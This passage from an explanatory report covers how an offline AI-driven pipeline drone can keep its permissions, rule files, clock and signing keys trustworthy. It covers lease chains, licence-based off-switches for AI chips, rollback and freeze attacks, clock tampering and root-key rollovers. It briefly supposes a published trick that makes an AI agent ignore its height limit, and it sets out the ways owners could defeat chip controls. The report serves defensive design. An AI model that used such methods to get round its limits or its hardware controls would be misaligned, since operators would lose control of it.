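The limit on duration alone doesn't stop a permission from outlasting the one it came from. Suppose the drone has a ten-day permission and on the eighth day gives the ground robot a ten-day permission. The second is no longer than the first, but it would run until day eighteen. Tallam prevents this by checking the whole chain each time and allowing an action only if every agent in the chain holds an unexpired permission for it. The ground robot therefore loses its permission on day ten, along with the drone.

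Each agent signs the permission it passes on, so nobody can remove a link from the chain or extend a permission's term without invalidating a signature. Each check took less than ten microseconds in Tallam's trial version, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with working agents. The expiry of a permission also does not undo a job that the ground robot has already begun.

### Who does the checking

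In Deochake's design, a service outside the agent decides whether to accept the agent's permission, just as the office door checks the delivery robot's certificate. The pipeline drone might need such a permission to use a shared charging station, which can refuse an expired one even if an intruder controls everything on the drone. A one-day lease works well here because a drone that has been out of contact can still fly home and renew it.

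The drone has to check its own lease for flying or taking pictures, as the workstations did in Gray and Cheriton's system. Gray and Cheriton assumed that the workstations would follow the protocol. An intruder who controls the drone's software can skip the check, unless it runs in a part of the drone that the agent cannot change, such as the interlock between the model and the motors. Anyone with physical possession of the drone can also open it and tamper with that part.

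An operator can therefore set different lease lengths for the two kinds of permission. Access to the charging station might last a day and permission to fly two weeks. But the one-day lease protects only the station and doesn't stop the drone from flying.

### Chips that stop when their licence runs out

The most detailed designs for a device that checks its own lease come from proposals to control the chips that train large AI models. Governments want to be able to disable smuggled chips, but the owner can block any order to stop, just as the holder of a drone can unplug its antenna. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that expiring licences are the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. It also suggests that a chip without a licence could keep a basic set of safe functions.

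*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that existing chips might support after an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the chip. A licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip's operation.

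1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence that carries the regulator's signature, names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
2. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip works.
4. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it refuses to compute.

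Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At an illustrative 1.5 billion cycles a second, that is nearly eight days of continuous work.

The chip can receive a new licence without a network connection. Petrie suggests that the owner of an isolated chip could email its identification number to the regulator and load the licences the regulator sends back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise allows for licences on physical media and in-person renewals. A technician could bring a drone its next licence on a memory stick, although each licence would then have to last until the next visit.

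The design needs firmware that the owner cannot replace with an altered or older version, and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 chip has both. Petrie concedes that several attacks remain possible. An owner could tamper with the meter, disable the part that halts the chip, or save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Anyone who obtained the regulator's signing key could make new licences.

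*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes stronger protection for future chips. The maker would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function. On a chip like the H100, 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of the area. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions beside them. Each circuit would generate a random number and accept only a licence made for that number, so nobody could reuse an old licence.

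Petrie lists further risks, including backdoors added during manufacture and laser or voltage pulses that make a circuit skip its check. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop permanently. Licences should last for days, and people should be able to carry them in on storage devices, so that the chips keep working when the network fails.

These designs would need changes before they suited a drone, because drones switch off often. In the 2024 version, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, so a drone that shuts down after every flight would use one licence per flight. Petrie's preferred way of recording used licences takes up permanent memory, which may have room to record only tens or hundreds of them. In the 2025 version, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip starts, and the new licence has to match a new random number.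 If a drone's battery died while it was out of range, the drone could not start again until somebody carried that number to the issuer and brought back a licence.

The protection is also weaker for a single device. Petrie's firmware design assumes that a skilled attacker could break into one chip but would struggle to break into the thousands needed to train a large model. Someone who steals a drone has to break into only one.

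Simple forms of chip licensing already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Secure meters are further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had the meters.

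### How long should a lease be?

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should allow, which depends on how long the device is likely to be out of contact. Suppose the drone's outages last two days on average and follow an exponential distribution, so an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that last longer than L days is then e^(−L/2). If the operator renewed an L-day lease just before the link failed, the lease would lapse in the same share of outages.

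| Length of lease | Outages in which it lapses | Average time without permission per outage | Longest survival of a withdrawn permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 61% | 29 hours | 1 day |
| 6 days | 5% | 2.4 hours | 6 days |
| 14 days | 0.1% | 3 minutes | 14 days |

A drone with 20 outages a year would lose its permission about 12 times a year with a one-day lease, once a year with a six-day lease, and once in 55 years with a fourteen-day lease. These figures assume that the drone renewed its lease just before each outage. If it last renewed three days before, a six-day lease would lapse in 22 per cent of outages, so the drone should renew at every contact.

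The last column of the table gives the worst case. If the operator withdraws permission during an ordinary outage, the drone receives the withdrawal when the link returns, on average two days later, even if its lease has longer to run. An intruder gets the full fourteen days only if they block the link or the drone never comes back into contact. A long lease is therefore reasonable where deliberate blocking is unlikely, or where an intruder could do little harm in two weeks.

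Some real outages never end. Suppose one in a hundred is permanent. Out of 1,000 outages, a one-day lease would lapse in about 610, and only ten of those drones would be gone for good. A fourteen-day lease would lapse in about eleven, ten of them permanent. With the fourteen-day lease, the operator could treat almost every lapse as a lost drone, but a longer lease would not have saved those ten.

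If a device never reconnects, its last lease eventually expires, and the length of that lease determines how long the device can keep working.

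## How can an offline device tell that its rules are old?

Suppose the operator sets a maximum age of thirty days for the pipeline drone's map of restricted zones. To apply this limit, the drone needs the map's date, which the operator can sign, and today's date, which must come from something on board once the link is down. It must also reject an old map that somebody passes off as a new one.

### Where the time comes from

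Many devices keep time with a real-time clock, a low-power circuit that keeps counting while the rest of the device is off. Its drift matters little for a thirty-day limit or a long lease. A flat battery is a bigger problem, because the clock restarts from a default date and somebody has to set it again. *TimeTravel* (2024) describes how attackers can also shift the clock's time with sound waves, from a distance and without any access rights on the device.

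A drone outdoors can also get the time from GPS satellites without a network. But attackers often fake the civilian signal, so Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software, advises against using GPS as a secure time source. According to its guidelines, if a vehicle's clock is too far ahead, valid files look expired and the vehicle cannot update. If the clock is too far behind, an attacker can pass off expired files as current.

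Some chips contain a counter that can only go up. It shows the order of events but doesn't give the date. It can still reveal that the device's clock is wrong. If the counter records 40 days of running time since the map arrived, the map is at least 40 days old, whatever date the clock shows.

The last source is a signed statement of the time. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, specify a protocol for devices that start with no idea of the date:

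1. The device sends a time server a random number.
2. The server signs a reply that contains its current time, a margin of error and a value calculated from the device's request.
3. The device checks the signature with a public key it already holds. Nobody could have predicted the random number, so the server must have signed after step 1, and an attacker cannot use a recording of an old reply.

A device using Roughtime can also send linked requests to several servers, so that a server that gives a false time leaves signed proof of it. The IESG, which approves internet standards, has approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol.

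A drone out of range cannot carry out this exchange, but it can still use the last signed date it received. If that date is 1 June, today is 1 June or later. Uptane applies this rule in vehicles, whose computers refuse any time earlier than one they have already seen with the same signature. This limits how far back anyone can set the clock, but the true date could still be any amount later than the last signed one.

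### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, an attacker gives the device an older version of a file, which still has a valid signature. Suppose the drone holds version 12 of the map, which includes a new airfield, and the attacker loads version 9, which does not. A version floor prevents this. The drone stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any version below 12.

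In a freeze attack, an attacker withholds new versions so that the old one looks current. Suppose the operator publishes version 13, but an attacker who controls the relay station keeps answering the drone's requests with version 12. The drone's version floor does not help, because it rejects only versions below 12. To limit the attack, the operator regularly signs a statement that a certain version is the newest, and each statement has an expiry date. The attacker can repeat an old statement only until it expires, provided that the drone's clock is right.

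### The Update Framework, role by role

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification that combines these remedies. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular systems for installing Linux software. TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and a small file that has a version number and an expiry date.

The division is clearest when two parties write the drone's rules, for example when the aviation authority signs the zone map and the operator signs the height limits.

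| Role | What its file contains | What the drone can detect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Files signed with a key that the root file no longer lists |
| Targets | The size and fingerprint of each rule file | A rule file that somebody has altered or swapped |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | A targets file older than one already seen, or a combination that the operator never released |
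| Timestamp | The version and fingerprint of the newest snapshot | A freeze, once the last timestamp file has expired |

The snapshot matters when rules depend on each other. If the authority changes its map from feet to metres and the operator changes the height limits to match, a drone with the new map and the old limits could fly at the wrong height. Each file would have a valid signature, but the pair would not match any snapshot.

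When the drone makes contact, its software works through the files in this order:

1. It records the time and uses that time for every expiry check in this session.
2. It fetches any newer root files and checks that the latest has not expired. (Replacing the root keys belongs to the next section.)
3. It fetches the timestamp file, checks the signature and compares the version number with the stored copy. A lower number means a rollback. An equal number means that there is nothing new, and the session ends. If the number is higher, the software checks the expiry date.
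4. It fetches the snapshot and checks that it matches the timestamp file, has valid signatures and has not expired. It also checks that no targets file has disappeared or gone down in version.
5. It checks the targets files in the same way, downloads the new rule file and compares its size and fingerprint.

The key for the timestamp file sits on an online server, where it is easier to steal, because an automatic process has to sign the file frequently. TUF limits the damage, since a thief who has only this key cannot sign a new map. The thief can still prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires, or sign a timestamp file with a version number so high that the drone rejects every later one as a rollback. When the operator replaces the stolen key, the drone therefore deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, so that it no longer compares new files with the old version numbers.

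Anyone who controls a device's connection can block updates sent through The Update Framework (TUF). The TUF specification requires only that the software detect this, and leaves the response to whoever builds the device. It also lists wrong clocks among its open questions, and suggests that some devices may need a "no, my clock is supposed to be wrong" mode.

TUF checks expiry when the software looks for updates, which leaves a further gap for a rule set. If a check fails, the session ends and the installed files stay in use. Read literally, step 3 compares version numbers before it checks expiry, so the session ends without an error when an attacker resends the stored timestamp file. The drone therefore also needs to check the age of its stored files before it acts on them.

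A device that is cut off for good receives no new files, and its four stored ones expire one after another. Their expiry shows only that the period the operator vouched for has ended. None of them can show whether the operator has published a newer map since the last contact. A map can be stale because it has passed its maximum age or because a newer version has replaced it, and the drone can detect only the first. It therefore treats a 31-day-old map as stale even if nothing has changed, and a two-day-old map as current even if the operator replaced it yesterday.

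### Uptane's two repositories

A car contains many small computers, some too weak to check a long series of signatures. Uptane adapts TUF to these computers by using two separate repositories of signed files. The Image repository holds the software the carmaker has released. People control it and keep its most important keys offline. The Director repository is automated and keeps an inventory of vehicles. On demand, it signs instructions about which software each computer should install.

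In full verification, a computer checks the time, then the Director's four files, then the Image repository's, and confirms that both sets give the same size and fingerprint for the new software. An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose only from software that the maker released. A release counter, which the Image repository also signs, prevents the attacker from choosing an obsolete version.

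Partial verification covers only the time and the Director's targets file. An attacker with the Director's targets key and access to the car's internal network could make a computer that does only partial verification install malicious software. Each car must have at least one computer that performs full verification and passes files on to the others. On the drone, a computer powerful enough to run an AI model could easily do full verification, while a small motor controller might be capable of only partial verification.

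Uptane also has each vehicle report the software installed on each of its computers and the latest time each computer could verify. The maker can then see which vehicles have fallen behind, as long as they are in contact.

Uptane (2022) requires every computer to have a secure source of time, but version 2.0.0 removed the standard's own time server and left implementers to choose a source. The guidelines suggest that the Director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files expire after about a day and its root file after about a year. If the operator set the maximum age of the drone's map to one day, the map would be stale after the first day without contact. With a thirty-day maximum, a freeze attack could go undetected for up to thirty days. Uptane lists long periods offline among the circumstances that can defeat its procedures, since a vehicle may miss updates it needs.

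### A check the drone can run alone

The drone can apply these ideas before every flight, and at intervals during it, using five stored items: the rule file with its version number v, the operator's latest signed statement that v is the newest version (dated t), the version floor F, the latest date L that the drone has recorded, and the maximum age A.

1. **Signature.** Check the signatures on the rule file and the statement, back to the root of trust, and check that the statement refers to this file. If anything fails, the state is *invalid*.
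2. **Version floor.** If v is lower than F, the state is *invalid*. If v is higher, raise F to v once the file is safely installed.
3. **Time.** Read the clock. If it has lost power since somebody last set it, or shows a date earlier than L, the state is *age unknown*. Otherwise record the clock's date as the new L.
4. **Age.** Subtract t from the clock's date. If the result is greater than A, the state is *stale*. Otherwise it is *current*.

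What the agent may do in each state is a separate decision, covered in a later section. The table shows the results for version 12 of the map, with a statement dated 1 March and a maximum age of thirty days.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The drone runs the check on 20 March | Current, 19 days old |
| It runs the check on 5 April, with no contact since 1 March | Stale, 35 days old |
| Somebody loads version 9 | Invalid, because the floor is 12 |
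| The clock's battery fails and it restarts at 1 January 2020 | Age unknown |
| The operator publishes version 13 on 10 March, but the drone is out of range on 20 March | Current, which is wrong |

If the rules have not changed, the operator only has to send a new statement, not the whole map.

A draft advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), recommends much the same measures. Its example is a thermostat whose updates include a signed list of properties, such as a date, an expiry time and a rollback counter. The thermostat keeps its own version record in protected memory. It also stores each download in a separate area first, so a power cut during the download leaves the working software untouched.

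### Updates that somebody carries in

The drone runs the same four steps however a file reaches it. A technician can bring version 13 on a memory stick, together with its signatures, the latest statement and any newer root files. Uptane describes a similar case where a car maker mails USB sticks to owners and dealers to fix a keyless entry system that has been locking people out.

The files on a stick don't update after somebody copies them onto it. If a technician copies a statement dated 1 April and reaches the drone on 20 April, the map is 19 days old and expires in 11 days. If a second technician arrives with an older stick that holds version 12, the drone rejects it because that version is below its version floor. ENISA warns that manual updates carry a higher risk of user error, and the version floor can catch errors such as mixing up sticks.

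The technician could also correct the drone's clock. The drone could display a random number, and the technician could drive to somewhere with a phone signal, send the number to a Roughtime server and bring back the signed reply. If the trip takes two hours, the server signed the reply at some point during those two hours. The drone's time would then be wrong by at most two hours plus the server's margin of error, which is accurate enough for a thirty-day limit.

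### How well home devices protect their updates

Many devices on sale seem to fall short of these designs. In *SUIT* (2026), Usman, Süren and Asplund started updates on ten home devices (an Apple TV, a Fire TV, a Sony television, a smart speaker and six cameras) and recorded the traffic on a small computer that served as the wifi access point. Three of the ten were already up to date.

They found that weak cipher suites, the sets of algorithms that protect a connection, dominated the encrypted traffic. Some certificates were less secure than the US standards institute NIST recommends from 2031. The fuller account, *Security of Update-related IoT Traffic Evaluation*, reports that all ten devices used encryption for some connections, but eight also sent or received unencrypted web traffic. The researchers also measured how random the data looked, since well-encrypted data looks almost completely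 random. Four devices scored high, three were in the middle and three scored low. But two of the low scorers had no update to download, and one of those, the Sony television, produced only 51 packets of data.

The researchers added an older collection of traffic from 81 devices. Of 6,315 update-related exchanges, 2,415 were unencrypted, 106 were encrypted and the rest were unclear. These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers searched for words such as "firmware", which are hard to find in encrypted traffic, and because one model of smart plug produced half of the unencrypted exchanges.

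*Security of Update-related IoT Traffic Evaluation* also infers from the weak cipher suites that the devices do not check a separate signature on the update. Weak cipher suites do not show this, and the researchers did not test it. TUF, for example, is designed to be secure even over an unencrypted connection because it relies on signed files for protection. The inference may still be right for some products. Bradley and Barrera, in *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, describe devices that downloaded updates over unencrypted connections with no added protection against tampering.

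Even if every file has a valid signature, unencrypted requests can reveal which version a device runs. An eavesdropper near the pipeline could identify the drone that still has last year's map.

### What an owner can undo

These measures protect the drone against somebody who interferes with its messages, but an owner who holds the hardware could set the clock back each night to the last date the drone recorded. The map would then never appear to be thirty days old. A counter of running time would eventually expose this, unless the owner could reset the counter too.

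The owner could also copy the drone's entire memory on 1 March and restore it in June. The restored map, version floor and recorded date would agree with one another, so the check would pass once the owner had set the clock back to March. ENISA therefore recommends protected or tamper-evident storage for the rollback record, such as a hardware counter that nobody can lower. Finally, the owner could install software without the check, unless the chip starts only software signed by the maker.

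Secure hardware makes each of these harder. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, ARM's TrustZone, a protected part of many processors, has direct access to a secure counter and timer. But any program that needs the trusted time must run inside the protected part, which gives attackers more code to search for flaws. The survey also found that these systems lack a secure way to synchronise the clock with the outside world.

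Other protected compartments, such as Intel's SGX, have no clock of their own and get the time from outside. Whoever controls the computer can make that time jump or run at the wrong speed, as Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) explain in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. They examined Triad, a protocol in which several machines help one another keep the right time. An attacker on one machine could push honest machines to dates far in the future, and those machines then passed the error on. In a fleet of robots that shared time this way, one hijacked robot could make every robot's rules look stale at once. *TriHaRd* (2025) presents a protocol meant to resist such attacks and tests it with one malicious machine among three.

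An owner with enough time and skill can still tamper with the device, and physical attacks are outside Uptane's scope. Uptane is also not designed to stop owners from replacing the maker's computers with parts from other companies. The maker may detect such a part from the unfamiliar key in the vehicle's next report, but a device that stays offline sends no reports.

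## What happens when the keys that sign the rules expire?

Each of the pipeline drone's checks ultimately relies on a public key that the drone already holds. Such keys usually come in certificates that expire, and a device can easily outlast its certificate. The effect depends on whether anything enforces the expiry date. Certificates on Windows computers and Google's Chromecast players both reached their expiry dates recently, with opposite results.

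### Computers that kept starting

Secure Boot is a check that a computer's firmware makes before the operating system loads. The firmware verifies the signature on each program in the start-up sequence and refuses to run any it doesn't trust. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), a hierarchy of keys controls what the firmware trusts:

1. The platform key, which usually belongs to the hardware maker, authorises changes to the enrolment keys.
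2. The enrolment keys, one of which is Microsoft's, sign changes to two lists.
3. The allowed list holds the certificates whose software may run. The forbidden list holds revocations.

Since 2012, Windows computers have carried the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. All of them have now expired.

| 2011 certificate | What its key signs | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment key | Changes to the two lists | 24 June 2026 |
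| Third-party software | Other companies' boot loaders and add-on firmware | 27 June 2026 |
| Windows production | The boot loader that starts Windows | 19 October 2026 |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that computers without the 2023 replacement certificates still start normally and install ordinary Windows updates. But they can no longer receive new revocations, updates to the boot loader (the program that starts Windows), or fixes for flaws in the start-up sequence. If Microsoft later revokes a dangerous boot loader, a computer without the new certificates will still trust it. The computer fails open, and its owner has little reason to notice because everyday use stays the same.

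None of the three expired certificates is the platform key, so a hardware maker can still authorise a new enrolment key on a computer that missed the date, but this only helps if the maker still supports the model. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft had blocked a Secure Boot update that was failing on some computers. Some older computers that get no updates from their maker might never be able to install the new certificate. For machines on isolated networks, Microsoft offers only recommended methods and data from its rollout elsewhere.

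Microsoft's notices don't include a count of the computers that missed the change. TechRadar's *Still using Windows 10* (2026) cites a 36 per cent share for Windows 10 in January 2026. But many of those computers can get the new certificates through extended updates, and some newer computers may have failed to install them.

### Chromecasts that stopped working

On 9 March 2025, owners of second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play internet video on a television, began to see a message that their device was "untrusted". In *Chromecast chaos*, Cluley (2025) links the fault to an intermediate certificate, which sits between a root key and the certificates of individual devices. The certificate was valid for ten years, and apparently nobody at Google had renewed it. The affected devices all relied on it, so they failed together.

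The Chromecasts failed because other systems checked their certificates and enforced their expiry dates. Nothing in the devices had changed. One owner wrote in Google's support forum that a Chromecast could be set up again if the phone running the Google Home app had the wrong date. Google's own posts never named the cause.

Google (2025) began sending out a fix on 13 March and warned, "Your device must be connected to receive the update." Four days later it said it had solved the problem for most owners. Those who had tried a factory reset, a common first step with a faulty device, had to wait longer. A reset erases the wifi settings, so the Chromecast needed the phone app to reconnect and download the fix, but the app rejected the device. Google had to update the app too, and the new version reached all users on 20 March, eleven days after the expiry.

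The pipeline drone could suffer either kind of failure. Its charging station might reject a healthy drone because a certificate has expired, as happened to the Chromecasts. Or the drone's software might ignore a signing key's end date, so a thief who steals the key years later could still sign maps that the drone would accept. But if the software enforces the date before every flight, a forgotten renewal would ground the whole fleet at once.

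The drone can avoid this by checking the signing key's date only when a new map arrives. Once the drone has installed the map, it may rely on it until the map reaches its maximum age. The operator can then let a signing key expire without disabling drones that are working properly, but still has to give them the next key.

### How to replace a root key

An everyday signing key is simple to replace because the root key can sign a certificate for its successor. But no higher key can sign a replacement for the root key, as Huston (2026) points out in *Rolling the Root Key*. The usual solution is to have the old root key sign the new one while devices still trust the old one.

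The largest example is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many of them check signatures on the answers. Those signatures lead back to a single root key, and each of these resolvers stores the public half. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, and the company Verisign have now replaced this key twice. The dates below, from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, are for the second replacement:

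1. On 11 January 2025 the new key appeared beside the old one in the root's list of keys. The old key signed the list.
2. Resolvers that saw the new key started a 30-day timer. If the key was still in the list when the timer ended, they added it to the keys they trusted. The earliest date for this was 10 February 2025.
3. On 11 October 2026 the new key took over the signing.
4. On 11 January 2027 the list will show the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to delete it.
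5. On 22 March 2027 the old key will disappear from the list.

The 30-day wait prevents somebody who stole the old key from immediately making resolvers trust a key of their own (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019, *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*). But it makes the method harder to use on devices that are rarely online. A drone that used the same method would need at least two contacts 30 days apart, one to start the timer and one to confirm that the key was still there.

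The overlap from step 1 to step 3 lasted 21 months. A resolver that went offline just before the new key appeared could therefore stay offline for about 20 months and still return in time to complete the 30-day wait. IANA plans to replace the key every three years, with each new key on standby for about two years. The standby period means that most resolvers will already trust the next key if ICANN has to abandon the current one early.

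### What happened in 2018 and 2026

ICANN first planned to switch keys in October 2017. Two weeks before the date, about 8 per cent of the resolvers that reported their trusted keys had only the old one, and ICANN postponed the change for a year. The share rose in early 2018. Müller and colleagues traced many of these reports to a VPN app with a built-in resolver and a file that contained only the old key. The reports fell after the company updated its software. A robot maker could make the same mistake by copying an old software image onto new robots, which would leave the factory without the next key.

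The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2018. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) estimated that it affected 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of internet users, below the 0.5 per cent at which the planners had recommended reversing it. APNIC based the estimate on falls in the number of users it could see on 35 networks, and could not confirm that the new key caused every fall. Three of the networks seem to have restored service by turning off signature checks, which were still off a week later. Owners of a grounded robot might well turn off its signature checks too.

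Müller and colleagues identified 359 resolvers that stopped checking signatures properly and began sending many more requests for the root's keys. Of these, 218 recovered within an hour and 138 took longer, with a median of more than 39 hours. The other three were still failing when the measurements ended. The researchers assume that administrators repaired the resolvers that recovered quickly. A drone in a box beside a pipeline has no administrator nearby, so these recovery times are a poor guide to how quickly it would recover.

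Revoking the old key also caused a surge in requests, though ICANN had expected it to have no effect. By March 2019, Verisign's root servers were receiving 1.15 billion requests a day for the root's keys, which Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) puts at 75 times the level before the switch. Some resolver software repeats failed checks, and a fleet of robots that did this after a key change could overload its operator's server just when the robots needed it.

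Before the second switch, two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) used reports from the resolvers and found that more than 95 per cent had the new key after about 500 days. In April 2026, Huston tested users through online advertisements and found that fewer than 20 per cent of those whose resolvers checked signatures appeared to have the new key. Huston considered this improbable because the test depended on an error message that prompts a user's software to try another resolver.

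The outcome favours the higher figure. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October 2026 that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. If most of the users in Huston's test had really lacked the new key, they would have lost access to nearly every website. The announcement does not estimate how many users the switch affected, so nobody can yet compare it in detail with the 2018 switch.

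Some devices also keep trusting old keys after they are revoked. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still trust the root key that ICANN revoked in 2019. ICANN deleted the matching private key that year, so nobody can sign anything with it unless somebody copied it first. A drone operator can likewise destroy a retired signing key, which protects even drones that never receive the revocation.

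### Sleeping through one rotation, or two

Another Microsoft change, in 2027, will affect computers that have been switched off for a long time. Windows checks certificates to confirm that it has reached a real update server, and some of these certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most supported versions of Windows 10 got the replacements in the July 2026 update. A computer that is switched off before it gets that update and stays off until after 19 June 2027 will be unable to connect to Windows Update, even though the update it needs is available there.

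Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) describes how to recover computers that missed the update. Somebody can download it from a separate website and install it by hand, or an organisation can distribute it with its own management tools. Computers running an unsupported version of Windows need to be upgraded to a supported one first.

A resolver that was off from December 2024 to November 2026 has a similar problem. It trusts only the old root key, but only the new one now signs the list. It can still get the new key from IANA's website, which publishes the keys with a separate signature. Müller and colleagues note that Unbound, a common resolver program, does this when the automatic method fails. The drone could have a second route too, but only if it already holds another key to check what arrives that way.

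The Update Framework (TUF) deals with long absences by keeping a chain of numbered root files, which list the valid keys for every signing role. If the drone last saw root file 3 and the newest is file 7, its software works forward one file at a time:

1. It fetches file 4 and checks that enough of the root keys listed in file 3 have signed it. File 3 also states how many signatures are enough, so a thief with one stolen key cannot write a file 4 that asks for only one.
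2. It checks that enough of the root keys listed in file 4 have signed it too, so that the operator cannot switch by accident to keys that nobody holds.
3. It checks that the version number is exactly 4, then stores the file and repeats the process with files 5, 6 and 7.
4. When no newer file exists, it checks the expiry date of file 7. It ignores the dates on files 4 to 6, which may have passed years ago.

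A root file of, say, 5 kilobytes takes about four seconds to send over the drone's 9,600-bit-per-second link, so even ten missed files would fit into one short contact. A technician could also bring them on a memory stick. The operator has to keep every old root file available for as long as any drone might need it, but no longer needs the retired keys, because they signed their successors before they were destroyed.

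The table compares three designs. In each, the operator replaces root key A with key B, and later replaces B with C.

| What the drone can use | Absent while B replaces A | Absent until C has replaced B |
|---|---|---|
| Key A only | Rejects all new files | Rejects all new files |
| Key A, with B installed in advance | Switches to B | Rejects all new files |
| Key A and the chain of root files | Fetches one root file, then trusts B | Fetches two root files, then trusts C |

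A drone that already has the next key installed can therefore miss one rotation. If the operator changes keys every three years and always installs the next one early, the drone can be away for at least three years and still accept new files when it returns. Installing two future keys would allow at least six years, but the operator would have to create the keys earlier and keep them safe for much longer.

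The chain has no such limit, but it lets a thief do more damage with old keys. Someone who steals enough of the keys in file 3 can sign a false file 4 listing their own keys. A drone that has already moved on to the real file 4 will reject the false one, but a drone that has been offline since file 3 cannot tell which file 4 is genuine and will accept whichever arrives first. Refusing expired root files partway through the chain would make little difference, because the thief can write any date, and it would shut out legitimate drones that had been offline too long. The operator's best protection is to require signatures from several keys kept in different places and to destroy the old keys after each change.

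### When the algorithm gets too weak

An attacker may not need to steal a signing key. Many devices check signatures made with RSA, a method whose public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the two primes can calculate the signing key. Huston's point about long-lived keys applies especially here, because an attacker has as long to break a key as its owner keeps using it. If a drone stays out of reach for fifteen years, attackers have fifteen years to break the key it trusts, and computers will get faster during that time.

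The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, then rose twice in 16 days in September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. Both used AI coding agents to adapt open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis warned that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of these processors in data centres.

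The standard estimate for the best known factoring method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, gives an idea of the remaining distance. The work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. A 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. An old appliance that trusts a 1024-bit key therefore needs a new key now, but a 2048-bit key is safe from factoring unless somebody finds a much better method.

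Large quantum computers would break RSA keys of either size. Huston thinks it quite unlikely that anyone will be using such computers within five years, but he would plan for them if information has to stay secure for twenty. Signatures are at risk only once someone has a working machine, because a forger cannot trick a drone in the past. But a drone that still trusts an RSA key on that day will accept forged maps from then on. A version floor would not help, because the forger can choose a higher version number.

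The DNS root has used RSA since 2010, and neither change of key altered that. In early 2026, ICANN consulted the public about a new algorithm. Its *Public Comment Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes the 12 submissions as ranging from broad support to technical concerns. In *SAC133*, Hardaker (2026) records that ICANN's security committee supports a move to an algorithm called ECDSA. ECDSA has much shorter keys and signatures than RSA, but a large quantum computer would break both, so the root would still need to move to a quantum-resistant algorithm later.

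Changing the algorithm is harder than changing the key. The drone can store a new public key in a few hundred bytes, but it also needs software that can check the new kind of signature. If that software arrives as an update, the drone has to verify it with the old algorithm, so the update must reach the drone before the old algorithm becomes unsafe. Some chips have their first signature check built into the hardware, where no update can change it.

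A maker can prepare for this by installing two signature algorithms at the factory, one of them quantum-resistant, and requiring every update to carry a valid signature from each. A forger would then have to break both. The extra signature would add only a few seconds to each file transfer over the drone's slow link, and the protection would work even if the drone never went online again.

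## How long do connected devices go without updates?

With the right keys, the pipeline drone can accept a correction, but somebody still has to write it and get it to the drone. Patch lag is the time between the discovery or disclosure of a flaw and the installation of its fix on a device. Suppose a researcher publishes a trick that makes an AI agent ignore its height limit. Four delays follow:

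1. Noticing: the drone's maker finds out that its own product has the flaw.
2. Writing: engineers produce a fix and test it.
3. Delivering: the maker puts the fix into an update for this type of drone and offers it for download.
4. Installing: the drone receives the update and starts using it.

Most studies cover only one or two of these delays, and nearly all concern firmware and software libraries, not AI models or rule sets. A new rule file may install faster than firmware because the machine may not have to restart. A retrained model may take longer to prepare and test.

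### Flaws that makers miss

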